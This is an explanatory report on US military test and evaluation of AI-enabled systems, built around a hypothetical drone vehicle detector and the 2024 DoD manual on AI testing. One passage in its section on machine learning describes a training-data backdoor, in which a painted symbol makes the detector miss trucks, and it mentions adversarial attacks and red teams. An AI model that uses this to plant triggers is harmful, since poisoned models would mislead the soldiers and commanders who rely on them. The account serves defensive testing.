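# How the US Defense Department Tests and Evaluates AI-Enabled Systems

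## How does the US military test a system, and how independent are its testers?

The US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, tests the aircraft, vehicles, munitions and software it buys before issuing them widely to troops. It calls this work test and evaluation, which means running a system under chosen conditions and using the data to judge whether it does what is needed. The company that builds a system does some of the testing, and the government office that buys it does more. Military organisations outside that office run the last big tests before full production, overseen by a Pentagon official who reports to Congress. The department developed this arrangement for machines and for software that programmers wrote line by line. Since about 2020 it has been adapting its rules to systems with learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes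 from training on data.

### A drone with a vehicle detector

Suppose the Army wants a small reconnaissance drone that can find vehicles on its own. A camera on the drone feeds video to a detector, which is software that draws a box around anything it classifies as a vehicle. A soldier at a ground station looks at the boxes and decides what to report. The rules that would apply to this hypothetical drone are real. The detector is a learned component, while the airframe, radio and battery are conventionally engineered.

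The contractor trains the detector on thousands of aerial images in which people have marked the vehicles, rather than having a programmer describe what a truck looks like from 300 metres up. During training, a computer runs through the images repeatedly, adjusting the numbers inside the detector until its boxes come close to the human marks. The trained model is a large file of these numbers, now fixed, with a program that applies them to new images. Nobody can tell from the numbers how the model will treat a truck under a camouflage net, so engineers test it on images it did not train on and count how often it is right.

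Suppose 50 of 1,000 such images contain a vehicle. The detector raises an alarm on 60 images, and 40 of those alarms are right. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, here 40 out of 50, or 80%.

Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly. It is 97% here because the detector also correctly ignored 930 empty images. This figure makes the detector look better than it is, since one that never raised an alarm would score 95% on the same images without finding a single vehicle. Precision and recall also tend to trade off against each other. If an engineer makes the detector more sensitive, it will usually find more of the vehicles but raise more false alarms.

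### From the contractor's bench to the field

The drone's programme manager, the official who must buy and deliver it on budget and on time, has to plan the testing before there is a drone to test. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs the later stages of testing, the programme manager sets up a working group of future users, testers, intelligence staff and specialists in subjects such as statistics and AI. The group writes a test and evaluation master plan. A companion manual, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), treats the plan as an agreement between the programme manager and the testers on how much testing the system needs and why. The plan sets out objectives, methods, schedule, cost and who does what. It also specifies which measurements officials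 will want for each coming decision, such as whether to build a first batch.

The contractor tests the system first. It runs the detector on images it kept out of training, tests the camera on a bench and flies prototypes. Its own engineers do the work and see the results before anyone else, and the government usually pays through the development contract. How much the government sees depends heavily on the contract's terms, so the instruction directs the working group to define what access to the contractor's data, tools and test articles the contract must secure.

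*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, describes developmental testing as work that contractors and the government share to get feedback on the design before initial production or deployment. At an Army range, government testers might check whether the detector reaches the recall in its specification (85% in daylight, say), how far the radio carries and how heat affects the battery. Failures at this stage are useful because the engineers can still change the design. The programme pays for the testing, and the results go to the programme manager. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing across the department, approves the developmental part of the plan for some of the largest programmes and advises on others.

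Federal law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a system is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. An operational test agency outside the programme office plans and runs the test. The services' agencies are the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. The Joint Interoperability Test Command does similar work for defence agencies that belong to no single service. The Army command also runs the earlier developmental tests, while the Air Force has a separate Air Force Test Center for developmental work.

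For the drone, the Army command might train an ordinary scout platoon on the system and send it out against an opposing force with camouflage, decoys and jammers. Earlier trials with prototypes, which the department calls operational assessments, may already have revealed problems. The decisive event is the initial operational test and evaluation, which comes before full-rate production and requires drones that represent what the factory will deliver, with the software version intended for the field. The testers will record what the detector misses, but they will judge whether the platoon found the enemy column in time to act and whether it could keep its drones flying for a week. The department calls the first effectiveness and the second suitability. Suitability includes reliability, maintenance, training, safety, and the operators' workload and trust in the machine.

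The programme pays for this test too. The contractor's employees do not take part, except in jobs they would also do in war, such as repair. The agency then reports on the test. If the programme is important enough, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the Director) also writes a report. The Director is the Pentagon official who oversees all such testing, and the Director's staff analyse the data separately. On these programmes, if the testers lose or fail to collect required data, the test counts as incomplete under the Department of Defense instruction unless the Director waives the requirement.

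In practice the stages overlap. Department policy encourages integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers share events and data, so that data from an early flight can count towards the later operational evaluation. The operational test agency must set criteria beforehand for which of these data are good enough. It must also recheck accepted data if later changes to hardware or software may have affected them, which is demanding for a detector that the contractor retrains every month.

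Testing continues after the drone reaches its units. Follow-on operational tests check repairs and how the system handles new missions and threats, and the instruction calls for more dynamic follow-on testing for AI-enabled systems. The programme manager and the testers must also agree on what will trigger a new evaluation, such as the passage of time or a change in the operating environment. A separate manual, DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024), adds rules for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

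### Why Congress created the Director's office

The services had operational testers before Congress intervened. After the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a presidential commission, reported in July 1970, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard created the post of a Pentagon director with broad responsibility for all testing, according to Defense AT&L (2014), the department's acquisition magazine. The Department of Defense stated in its report on fiscal 1983 that each service had a test agency separate from the commands that developed and used its weapons. Those agencies reported to the chief of their own service, and then to the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

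The weak point was the chief, who might receive a bad test report on a weapon after asking Congress for the money to buy it. In 1983 *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, by Foelber and Hamm of the Heritage Foundation, called the reform then before Congress long overdue. Pentagon leaders objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, but Congress passed the law that September. The law was meant to protect operational testing permanently from the influence of the procurement bureaucracy, according to *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, an article from the watchdog group POGO. The pressure has not gone away. GAO found that programmes regularly start from optimistic assumptions about how a system will do in testing, and that costs grow and schedules slip once the tests contradict them.

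Three sections of federal law now set most of the rules for military testing. Section 139 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, establishes the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and can remove the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The Director and the Director's staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition. They may see any record in the department that the Director considers necessary and may send observers to any operational test.

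Each January the Director sends an annual report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress at the same time. The military departments may comment on the draft, but the Director can publish the report without their comments if they come late. In 1993 Congress deleted a sentence under which the Director reported to the Secretary personally, with no intervening review. In 1994 it gave the Director the right to communicate views to the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary without any other official's approval. Section 139 also provides for enough professional staff to do the job, a clause that drew new attention after the office made large cuts to its civilian workforce in 2025.

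Under Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. That testing may not begin until the Director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. Computer modelling, simulation or a review of programme documents cannot replace the field test. Afterwards, the Director must report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the report exactly as the Secretary received it, with any comments the Secretary attaches, and the department cannot make its final decision on full production until Congress has the report.

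The department has to wait for the Director's report, but nothing in section 4171 obliges it to act on an unfavourable one. It may even send a system into operational use before receiving the report, in which case the Director reports as soon as practicable after that decision. The Director can still make it hard for the department to buy a weapon that failed its tests without Congress knowing.

Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1986, also requires live fire testing. Testers fire the munitions an enemy would probably use at a combat-loaded vehicle or platform to see what happens to it and its crew, or fire a new munition at realistic targets to see what it does to them. The programme pays for these tests too. The statute's survivability rule covers major systems with features that protect their users in combat, so the imaginary reconnaissance drone, with nobody aboard,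 would normally fall outside it unless the Secretary designated it. If the drone carried a warhead, it might count as a munition or missile and need lethality tests. Department policy goes further than the statute. The 2024 instruction extends survivability testing to cyberattack and jamming, and the Department of Defense manual on master plans adds threats to a system's AI components.

How much of this would apply to the drone depends on its size and importance. The Director keeps an oversight list of programmes whose operational and live fire test plans need the Director's approval. The list includes programmes that meet the legal definition of a major defence acquisition programme. The Director can add others because they may grow past the cost threshold, because Congress or the department takes a strong interest in them, or because they provide a critical combat capability. The list had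 173 programmes in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A cheap drone that a single brigade buys might never be added, and its service could then decide how to test it without the Director's approval.

Congress has since created an alternative test pathway in the defence act of December 2025, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. The text, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, exempts programmes on that pathway from the master plan and the initial operational test if they follow a unified test strategy and a data strategy. The Director still evaluates those under oversight and has unrestricted access to the raw data, but can no longer insist on approving a test plan first. New software programmes and their associated hardware qualify, and the drone could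 well be among them.

### How close this comes to independent verification and validation

In engineering, verification means checking that each product of development meets its requirements, and validation means checking that the finished system serves its intended use. In independent verification and validation, a body separate from the developer does both. IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard on the subject, divides this independence into three kinds.

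Technical independence requires checkers who had no part in the development. They form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution, and use their own tools where possible, so that they do not repeat the developer's oversights. Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developer and the programme's management is responsible for the checking. That organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without anyone's prior approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checking budget, so that nobody can stop an unwelcome analysis by diverting its funds.

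The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation comes close to the model of managerial independence. The Director is outside the acquisition chain, and the office's reports reach Congress unedited. An operational test agency is less independent. It is separate from the programme manager but belongs to the service that wants the system, and it negotiates the test and evaluation master plan in a group that the programme manager convened. Developmental testers are the least independent, since they work for the programme and their job is to help it succeed.

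Several rules protect technical independence. A contractor that helped develop a system may not help set the criteria for data collection or evaluation in its operational test. The Director may not hire advisers who worked on the system unless the Director determines in writing that they will be impartial. The department's Inspector General reviews every such waiver. The operational test agency must itself accredit any simulation whose results it uses to judge effectiveness and suitability. However, the agency depends on the programme office for the data repository, the interface documents and much of its knowledge of how the system works internally.

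Operational testing differs most from the IEEE model in what the testers examine. Someone applying that standard to the drone would follow its development from the start, trace each requirement into the design and the code, and look for errors in both. An operational test agency does much less of this and judges the drone mainly by whether it helps the platoon with its mission. This can reveal problems that checking the specification would miss, such as a detector that meets every requirement but gives its operator too many false alarms. But a few weeks of flying cover only a small sample of the places, seasons and enemies the drone will meet, and any fault that does not show up in those weeks will still be there when the drone is fielded.

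Pentagon practice contradicts the standard most plainly on financial independence. Sections 4171 and 4172 both require that the money for tests come from the funds of the system under test, so a programme manager who is over budget has an obvious reason to want fewer flights. The law partly offsets this incentive. The Director's approval of a test plan covers its funding, and for major programmes the Director decides how many drones the department must buy for the operational test. The Director's office has a separate line in the President's budget, so a programme cannot cut the office's funding, though it can still claim that it lacks money for the test. If a system is not on the oversight list, its test funding does not need the Director's approval.

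Independent testing also starts late. Section 139 forbids giving the Director any responsibility for developmental testing beyond advising the officials who run it. This matters little for an airframe or a radio, because soldiers in a field test will soon notice if either is bad. It matters more for a detector, because most of the images behind its precision and recall figures are run during contractor and developmental testing, when the company and the programme manager choose the images and tally the results.

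## Why did machine learning not fit the existing test rules?

The drone's testers have to use results from the conditions they tried to predict how it will perform in others. They have good reason to do this for the airframe and the radio, based on four assumptions: engineers can trace each requirement to a part of the design, similar conditions give similar results, troops receive the same version that passed the tests, and someone can find and remove the cause of a fault. The vehicle detector undermines all four assumptions, some more than others.

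### What a learned component does to the assumptions

Suppose the drone must turn for home when its battery falls to 20%. A programmer writes a line that compares the charge with 20, and a tester can find that line, read it and run it. Testers can also measure how much of the program their tests have run, which helps them decide when to stop testing. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2021) lists the usual measures, such as the share of statements, branches and paths that the tests reach.

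The detector's code multiplies and adds numbers, and no line of it describes a truck. It goes through nearly the same steps whether the image shows a truck, a barn or an empty field, so a single image can bring the statement count close to 100%. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a journal article on defence testing, describes such counts as inadequate for learned models. Researchers have tried substitutes, such as counting how many of the network's artificial neurons the test images activate, but a high count does not show that the detector identifies trucks correctly. What the detector treats as a truck depends on the training images and the marks people drew on them. Errors can occur in those images and marks, in the training program or in the software library it uses, so the article lists all of them as things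 to test.

Machine learning also breaks the assumption that a system will perform similarly under similar conditions. A radio that works at two kilometres and at four over open ground will almost certainly work at three, but an image detector may draw a box around a truck at noon and miss the same truck an hour later, when the shadow has moved. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, most models are deterministic once deployed, so the same image always produces the same boxes. Randomness in the model is therefore seldom the cause, though people often blame it. The noise comes from the camera and the weather, as it does with any sensor, but theory gives little idea how a model will respond to degraded data, and the model often fails in ways that make no sense to a person.

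An enemy can look for such failures. However, the National Academies found that most published attacks assume the attacker has free access to the model, which ordinary military security should prevent. They were more worried about backdoors. If someone tampers with the training data so that the model fails to detect a truck when a particular painted symbol is in view, the best current tests may not reveal the backdoor until the symbol appears in front of the camera.

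Most current models do not learn after deployment, according to a National Academies study. Accounts of military AI often describe models that learn in the field, however, and an earlier chapter of the same study lists continual learning among the main differences from ordinary systems. The drone's detector would be the same file after the test as before it, but the contractor has good reasons to replace that file often, since the drone will meet terrain that the training images lacked. A programmer can edit the battery rule without changing the rest of the program, whereas retraining on snow scenes can change any number in the detector, including the ones that made it good in the desert. Even two training runs on the same data can produce different detectors, because training usually starts from random values and takes the images in random order. A test result therefore applies only to the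 file that was tested.

When a test shows that the detector missed a truck, nobody can tell where in the network the calculation went wrong. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that engineers therefore cannot adjust a few numbers to remove that one error. They can add similar images to the training data, retrain, and check whether the new version is better overall.

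Causes outside the network are easier to find. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to run commercial object detectors on drone video, tested each model on data that the vendors had never seen. In 2019 or 2020, an update to a fielded model scored worse than its predecessor, though every earlier update had been an improvement. Testing on more data produced the same result. The team could not tell whether the model or the test was at fault, but it held the update back even though troops needed it at once. The vendor had lost several key data scientists, and their replacements had delivered the update without testing it enough. The National Academies conclude from this that the government should check vendors' results itself or hire a disinterested third party to do so. The Maven testers could check the results without knowing anything about the faulty numbers inside the model.

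### How much ordinary engineering already covers

Some specialists think the novelty is overstated. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) holds that the goals of testing have not fundamentally changed and that many of the supposedly new problems already exist in today's systems. Even the National Academies, which wanted large reforms, wrote that the systems engineering principles behind earlier aircraft and weapons apply equally to AI.

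The best support for this view is statistical. The imaginary detector found 40 of 50 vehicles. The 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from 67% to 89%, so the test does not show whether it meets a specification of 85%. Estimating recall to within three percentage points would take nearly 700 vehicles. If the Army wanted an equally precise estimate for each of the twelve combinations of three kinds of terrain, day or dusk, and with or without camouflage nets, it would need more than 8,000.

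Testers have long been able to reduce such numbers through design of experiments, in which they choose combinations of conditions so that each test gives information about several factors at once. If dusk lowers recall by about the same amount everywhere, every truck filmed at dusk helps measure that effect, whatever the terrain. Freeman (2023) recommended the method as a best practice for testing AI-enabled systems at every level, from the model alone to the operational test. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviews other borrowed methods. Engineers can inject errors to make failures happen sooner. One test plan for self-driving cars treats each time the automation disengages as a random event, and balances the risk of accepting a bad car, the risk of rejecting a good one, and the length of the test.

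Systems engineers can also design around a component they do not fully trust. The chipmaker NVIDIA told the National Academies committee that in its self-driving work, it assumes an AI component will always have some way to fail and that no formal method can prove one correct. One of its designs pairs a neural network with conventional rule-based software, and a third module decides between them. If each of the two fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million cases. This calculation can't be relied on for two neural networks, because both might miss the same truck under netting, and there is no known way to measure how often that would happen.

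The sceptics are right that nobody needs to trace a requirement to a line of code if a well-designed test can measure how often the component meets it. But the confidence interval holds only for images like the ones in the test, and an enemy will try to supply different ones. To use design of experiments, testers also need to know which factors matter. Physics gives them most of these for a radio, but they have to discover them for the detector, so Freeman's list includes learning the critical factors and measuring how well the test data cover them. Involving people adds another limit, because a scout platoon can work through only a few cases while the model needs a great many. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* treats this mismatch as an unsolved problem. Testers can therefore use existing statistics to work out how many images they need and in what mix, but they have to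 find representative images separately and repeat much of that work after each substantial retraining.

### What testers had to go on from 2020 to 2023

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Maven's testers then had to check models against these principles, which included no way to measure compliance. The department's general testing instruction, issued the same year, did not discuss AI. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, reported that AI would need "an entirely new type" of testing. It asked the services to test continuously from the first requirements and to monitor systems in use.

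The Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's central AI office, had started a test directorate under Jane Pinelis, who had led the testing for Maven. In an October 2021 talk, Pinelis (2021) said that five years earlier the field had only "boutique solutions" and high-level theory. More widely applicable research and concrete frameworks had followed, and she said the whole department would adopt them in about two years.

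The Joint AI Center became part of the new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) in 2022. That July, CDAO acknowledged in a short paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), that the five principles were not enough and that no single number could show a system was responsible. Since nobody could test every operating condition, programmes would have to build an assurance case, a structured argument that uses several kinds of evidence to show how they had reduced the risks. They would also have to keep monitoring the system after fielding it. CDAO later published playbooks for testers, but these were advisory. The National Academies recorded that, as of December 2022, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had issued no templates or best practices for AI.

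### The National Academies study for the Air Force

The 96th Test Wing, which tests weapons and command systems at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, requested the study together with Air Force Materiel Command. They wanted to know whether the Air Force Test Center could test AI-enabled systems rigorously under operational conditions and against realistic threats. The National Academies appointed a committee from universities, industry and national laboratories to compare Air Force methods with industry's, consider how AI could be corrupted in operation or by cyberattack, and recommend promising research. The committee first met in April 2022, held a workshop that June, visited Eglin and heard briefings into early 2023. The study came out in September 2023.

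The committee found little established practice to evaluate. It knew of no major unclassified Air Force programme that had acquired modern AI through the standard process. Of the 80 Air Force and Space Force projects with AI that GAO counted in April 2021, 74 were funded with research money. Each project had its own test methods, which were often sensible and borrowed from industry but would not scale. One speaker told the committee that Air Force testers were "not classically trained" for this kind of work.

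An official from the Director's office told the National Academies that the office's proven test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no proven replacements. No one could yet say how much testing was enough. The committee said this depends on the urgency, the risk, the size of the change since the last version and what the users will accept, which is reasonable but doesn't give a tester enough to plan a schedule.

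In older Air Force practice, an aircraft passed developmental testing, then operational testing, and testing ended some years later when the service declared the aircraft fully capable. The committee traced a hypothetical AI model through the same process and found that it would reach a unit where nobody was trained to monitor, retrain or recertify it. The committee wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, with designers, testers and users working together far more closely.

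The National Academies committee's first organisational recommendation was a single AI test champion, a general or senior civilian who would report to the Secretary of the Air Force. The Air Force already had a chief of AI test at Eglin, but that officer could not change practice in the three separate commands that test and evaluate its systems. The committee said nobody below the secretary and the two service chiefs could. As a precedent, it cited an earlier Academies study that had recommended a single leader for the Air Force's work on experimentation. The chief of staff put General Ellen Pawlikowski in charge before that study had finished, and the committee judged the result a great success. Pawlikowski later chaired the Academies' Air Force Studies Board, so this was not really an outside assessment.

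The committee also recommended independent red teams to attack AI models as an enemy might, better collection and storage of data, more training for testers, and measures of how well people and AI work together. When AI is part of a larger weapon, that weapon's master plan should normally include the AI testing. But one speaker described an AI component whose quick tests had to wait for a delayed flight programme, so the committee wanted much of the AI testing done before integration.

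The study is stronger on organisation than on technique. The committee worked from briefings and documents and ran no tests of its own. For its view of good commercial practice, it relied heavily on NVIDIA, where one of its two chairs worked, and on self-driving cars, which do not normally face jamming or an enemy who studies their weaknesses. Another member, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had founded the Joint AI Center's test directorate, whose work the study praises. Even so, the finding that guidance was missing does not depend on the committee's judgement, because the Director's own official confirmed it.

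### The Director's office looks for a framework

The Director's office held a workshop on AI testing in August 2023. On 18 October its chief learning and AI officer set out the remaining gaps in a briefing. Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, named the main risk as the services fielding such systems before testers could define and carry out adequate tests. (DOT&E is the Pentagon's abbreviation for the Director and the office.)

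The office had four research priorities. The first was to define what makes a test of an AI-enabled system adequate. In conventional software, code coverage had helped testers decide when to stop testing. The office also needed to work out how to set test requirements for systems that change over time, perhaps while in use, how to measure whether a system met the department's ethical commitments, and what cyber testers and red teams should do about AI.

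Testers already had several frameworks to consider. The Chief Digital and AI Office had separate ones for operational testing, human-system integration, responsible AI and other subjects, all related to the guides it would issue in April 2024. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, had built SEPTAR for the developmental test office to cover a system from requirements to retirement. According to MITRE's *Enhancing Testing Evaluation of AI Enabled DoD Systems using MBSE* (2024), a programme using SEPTAR fills in evaluation, data and model cards, and settles early who has rights to the data and the model. Pomales (2023), also of MITRE, advised programmes to keep the evaluation cards up to date after deployment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had published a general framework for managing AI risk, which the National Academies wanted the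 Air Force to adapt.

Alexander proposed combining the best parts of existing frameworks into one based on risk. The draft had eight steps, each matched to a step in the standards agency's process for managing risk, from preparation through authorisation to monitoring. The office would try the framework first on an unmanned underwater vehicle and revise it along the way. Other pilot cases included a light robotic combat vehicle and electronic warfare equipment. The plan also called for asking why previous efforts had failed.

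Under Pinelis's timetable, the whole department should have been adopting common frameworks by then, but the Director's office was still drafting one. It did not publish its binding manual on testing AI until December 2024. Guidance has since become much easier to find. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, most of them from the US, the UK or NATO.

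## What does the 2024 manual on operational testing of AI require?

Operational testers had no binding rules on AI until 9 December 2024, when Douglas C. Schmidt, then the Director, approved the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual has 16 pages of rules and a glossary. The department had not amended or replaced it by July 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, its official list of manuals, showed the original date and no change number. By then the department had added a manual on cyber testing to the same series.

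Schmidt approved the manual on the same day as four other manuals and the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the general instruction on operational and live fire testing. Testers have to read the manual and the instruction together because much of the manual adds to the instruction. For example, the manual's paragraph on operational testing requires the test agencies to follow the matching paragraph of the instruction and then adds duties for AI. The instruction already requires realistic threats, which can include an enemy's AI. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose entries run to April 2026, lists no amendment to the instruction.

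### Which systems the manual covers

The manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway, including secret programmes and systems such as missile defence that the department buys outside the standard process. Its glossary defines a system as AI-enabled if it uses AI for even part of its operation. The manual concentrates on supervised learning because test procedures for it are the most mature. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers for the training examples, and the drone's detector is a typical case.

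The manual does not cover three kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards; generative AI, which produces text, images or other content; and "other advanced types of AI", which it does not define. The department says it will update the manual once test procedures for these kinds of AI mature. The instruction does not exclude them. If the department acquires a text-generating planning tool as a system, the tool still needs operational testing, but the manual has no AI-specific rules for testing it.

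The manual excludes generative AI but still lists one of its faults among the conditions that test plans must account for. These are conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, and the manual gives data poisoning and hallucinations as examples. The glossary defines a hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. The manual does not explain why hallucinations are on the list.

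The problem is practical because many systems will contain both kinds of model. Suppose the drone's contractor adds a language model that turns the detector's boxes into a written report for the company commander. The manual requires testers to consider each model in a system and the combined result, yet its scope clause excludes one of these two models. A careful tester would compare the written reports with the video anyway, since a report of a nonexistent column could mislead the commander whatever technology produced it.

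### From the data to the complete system

The manual divides testing over a system's life into three parts: the data, the model alone, and the model inside the complete system. The system's users belong to the third part, but a separate paragraph lists what to evaluate about them, so testers have four things to cover.

The programme must produce a data management and validation plan. The plan identifies the datasets used to train, tune and test each model, and documents their preparation, quality and limitations. It must also describe the setting for which the developers trained the model and how the programme will keep its supply of data up to date. The drone's plan might show that all the training images came from desert ranges in summer, or that two groups of annotators had different rules for marking a half-hidden truck. The plan must also provide for an independent test dataset that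 the developer never sees.

Engineers can test the model by itself before anyone installs it in a drone. They might track its security, safety, bias and stability, including under attack, and link what it can do to what the system requires. They can also repeat the training until the model reaches the performance the programme requires. According to the manual, several training runs on the same data may produce different models. For the drone, the contractor could train the detector five times and compare the recall figures, since one good result may have been luck. The manual does not require a separate report on this work, but the results would provide much of the content for the model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs.

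The manual directs most of the effort to testing the model as part of the complete system. Testers must put the trained model on the hardware and software planned for the field, or in a suitable simulated environment, and run it through operational test cases. They must also consider the effects of compressing or converting the model. The detector may have reached 80% recall on a workstation, but recall could fall if engineers store its numbers less precisely to fit it on the drone's small computer. Testers could check for this with differential testing, one of the techniques the manual suggests, by feeding the same images to both versions and inspecting every image on which the two disagree.

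At this level, testers must provide evidence of how the model interacts with the other components and the crew, and of the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities. They must also characterise emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected behaviour that arises when components interact. For example, a brief flicker in the drone detector's boxes might be harmless when the boxes are only shown on a screen, but it might send the camera swinging back and forth if the camera automatically follows the boxes.

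These requirements bring operational testing closer to independent verification as IEEE 1012 describes it, because testers now also need to know what the training data contained and how the developer trained the model. They can then trace a failure in snow, for instance, to a training set without snow.

### What testers must do and what they may do

Under the manual, testing across the life cycle "must include" the data, the model and the integrated system. The manual also uses "must" for the contents of the data plan and for the integrated system, but its list of work on the model alone opens with "may include". Read literally, the manual requires testers to evaluate the model by itself but leaves the method to them.

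This freedom is defensible because contractors and developmental testers already run many tests on the model on its own, and an operational test agency with few AI specialists would waste their time by repeating good work. The drawback is that the agency can rely on the developer's side for the tests that the developer can most easily influence.

The manual makes other duties mandatory. An operational test agency must document unexpected outcomes, automate testing as far as possible and help make it possible to detect drift promptly. It must define the full range of conditions in which the system will operate, collect evidence, and explain why that evidence supports a judgement across the whole range. This requirement resembles the assurance case that CDAO called for in 2022, and it reflects the fact that testers cannot try the system in every condition. By contrast, the agency may choose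 to use data from the training phase to decide how much operational testing is needed, and the independent test dataset is allowed to contain synthetic images.

Some of the manual's wording is harder to interpret. Training and test datasets "should" be representative of operations, while the independent test dataset "will" be. The master plan must include model cards and data cards, but another paragraph has the programme manager provide for them "as necessary". The manual does not define the difference between these verbs, so a programme manager short of money could argue that some of these requirements are optional.

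The agency must also define what makes its test adequate, a question the Director's office had made its first research priority fourteen months earlier. The manual gives two examples of what agencies could measure: how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test data contain the combinations of features that occur in the real environment.

A test that covers every pair of conditions can still miss a detector fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. Of the drone's twelve combinations of terrain, light and camouflage nets, a well-chosen set of six can include every pair, such as forest with nets, forest at dusk, and nets at dusk, without including a netted truck in a forest at dusk. Combinatorial testing, which the manual also suggests, provides methods for choosing such sets. The agency still has to decide whether covering pairs is enough, and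 the manual gives no rule for that.

### Soldiers, trust and the five principles

Testers base the measures for users on the tasks that the person and the system share, and on what might stop them from succeeding. They evaluate whether the system is easy to use, how quickly it responds, and how often it does its tasks correctly or does something unintended. They also examine whether users can predict and interpret its actions, even outside its normal limits, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Testers also assess the instructions and support for users.

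For the drone, testers could pause the video before the boxes appear and ask a scout whether the detector will mark a partly hidden truck. Comparing the scout's answers with the boxes would show how well the scout understands the detector. Testers could also include scenes where the detector is known to fail and count how often the scout catches the mistake. The manual leaves the choice of method to the testers, but it calls for quantitative assessments of operators' mental and physical state.

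Two of the measures are oddly phrased. The manual describes workload as how much work the system can handle, whereas human factors specialists normally use the word for the burden on the operator. Testers are also to evaluate the "existence of confidence" between user and system. But a platoon that is highly confident in a poor detector may be worse off than one that doubts it, so testers would need to compare the scouts' trust with the detector's record.

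The evaluation of a system's effectiveness and suitability must also take account of the department's five ethical principles, and the master plan must document and demonstrate that the system is aligned with them in the context of its mission. For details, the manual refers testers to CDAO's responsible AI toolkit, a collection of assessments and documents for use throughout a system's life.

Some of the principles are easy to turn into tests. The glossary's definition of "governable" includes the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways, so testers can time how long a soldier needs to switch off the drone's boxes. "Reliable" calls for well-defined uses and testing within them. "Equitable" means fair and unbiased, which is harder to apply to a truck detector. Testers could reasonably interpret this as checking whether the detector mistakes civilian trucks for military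 ones more often in some regions than in others.

In January 2026, however, the political leadership issued an AI strategy with a section that promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead of "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy was meant to remove. The manual's wording did not change, so the duty to evaluate the principles still stands, but a programme manager who has read the strategy has little reason to spend much money on that evaluation.

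Even before the strategy, the guidance behind the principles was weaker than the manual. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a GAO survey of officials on ten AI projects. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets in a 2021 department memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction. The survey suggests that some programmes will reach operational testing with requirements that barely cover the principles their testers must evaluate, though some of the projects were at an early stage and the survey did not measure compliance with the manual.

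### The planning documents, applied to the drone

The manual adds eleven items to the test and evaluation master plan. The working group that writes the plan must now include experts in AI or autonomy, learning models and the related data. The table shows what each item might mean for the drone's detector.

| The master plan must include | What the drone's plan might contain |
|---|---|
| A scope informed by a risk-based level of test and a mission-based risk assessment | More flights over forest, where a missed column could surprise the platoon |
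| Data cards | Where the images came from, who marked them, and what they lack, such as snow |
| A process for developing and maintaining the test dataset and the independent test dataset | Who films new vehicles, how often, and who stores the images |
| Model cards | Intended altitudes and light, recall on each terrain, known failures |
| Accuracy, precision, recall and similar metrics, and a way to derive others for the mission | Those three figures, plus false alarms per hour of flight |
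| Simulation, with a strategy for verifying and validating it | Dust storms and heavy jamming that are rare or dangerous on a range |
| A strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming | Trials in which the same platoon searches with and without the boxes |
| Evidence of alignment with the five ethical principles | Records of the training data and a timed test of switching the detector off |
| Operational metrics that need re-evaluation in service | Time to find an enemy column, measured again after a camera upgrade |
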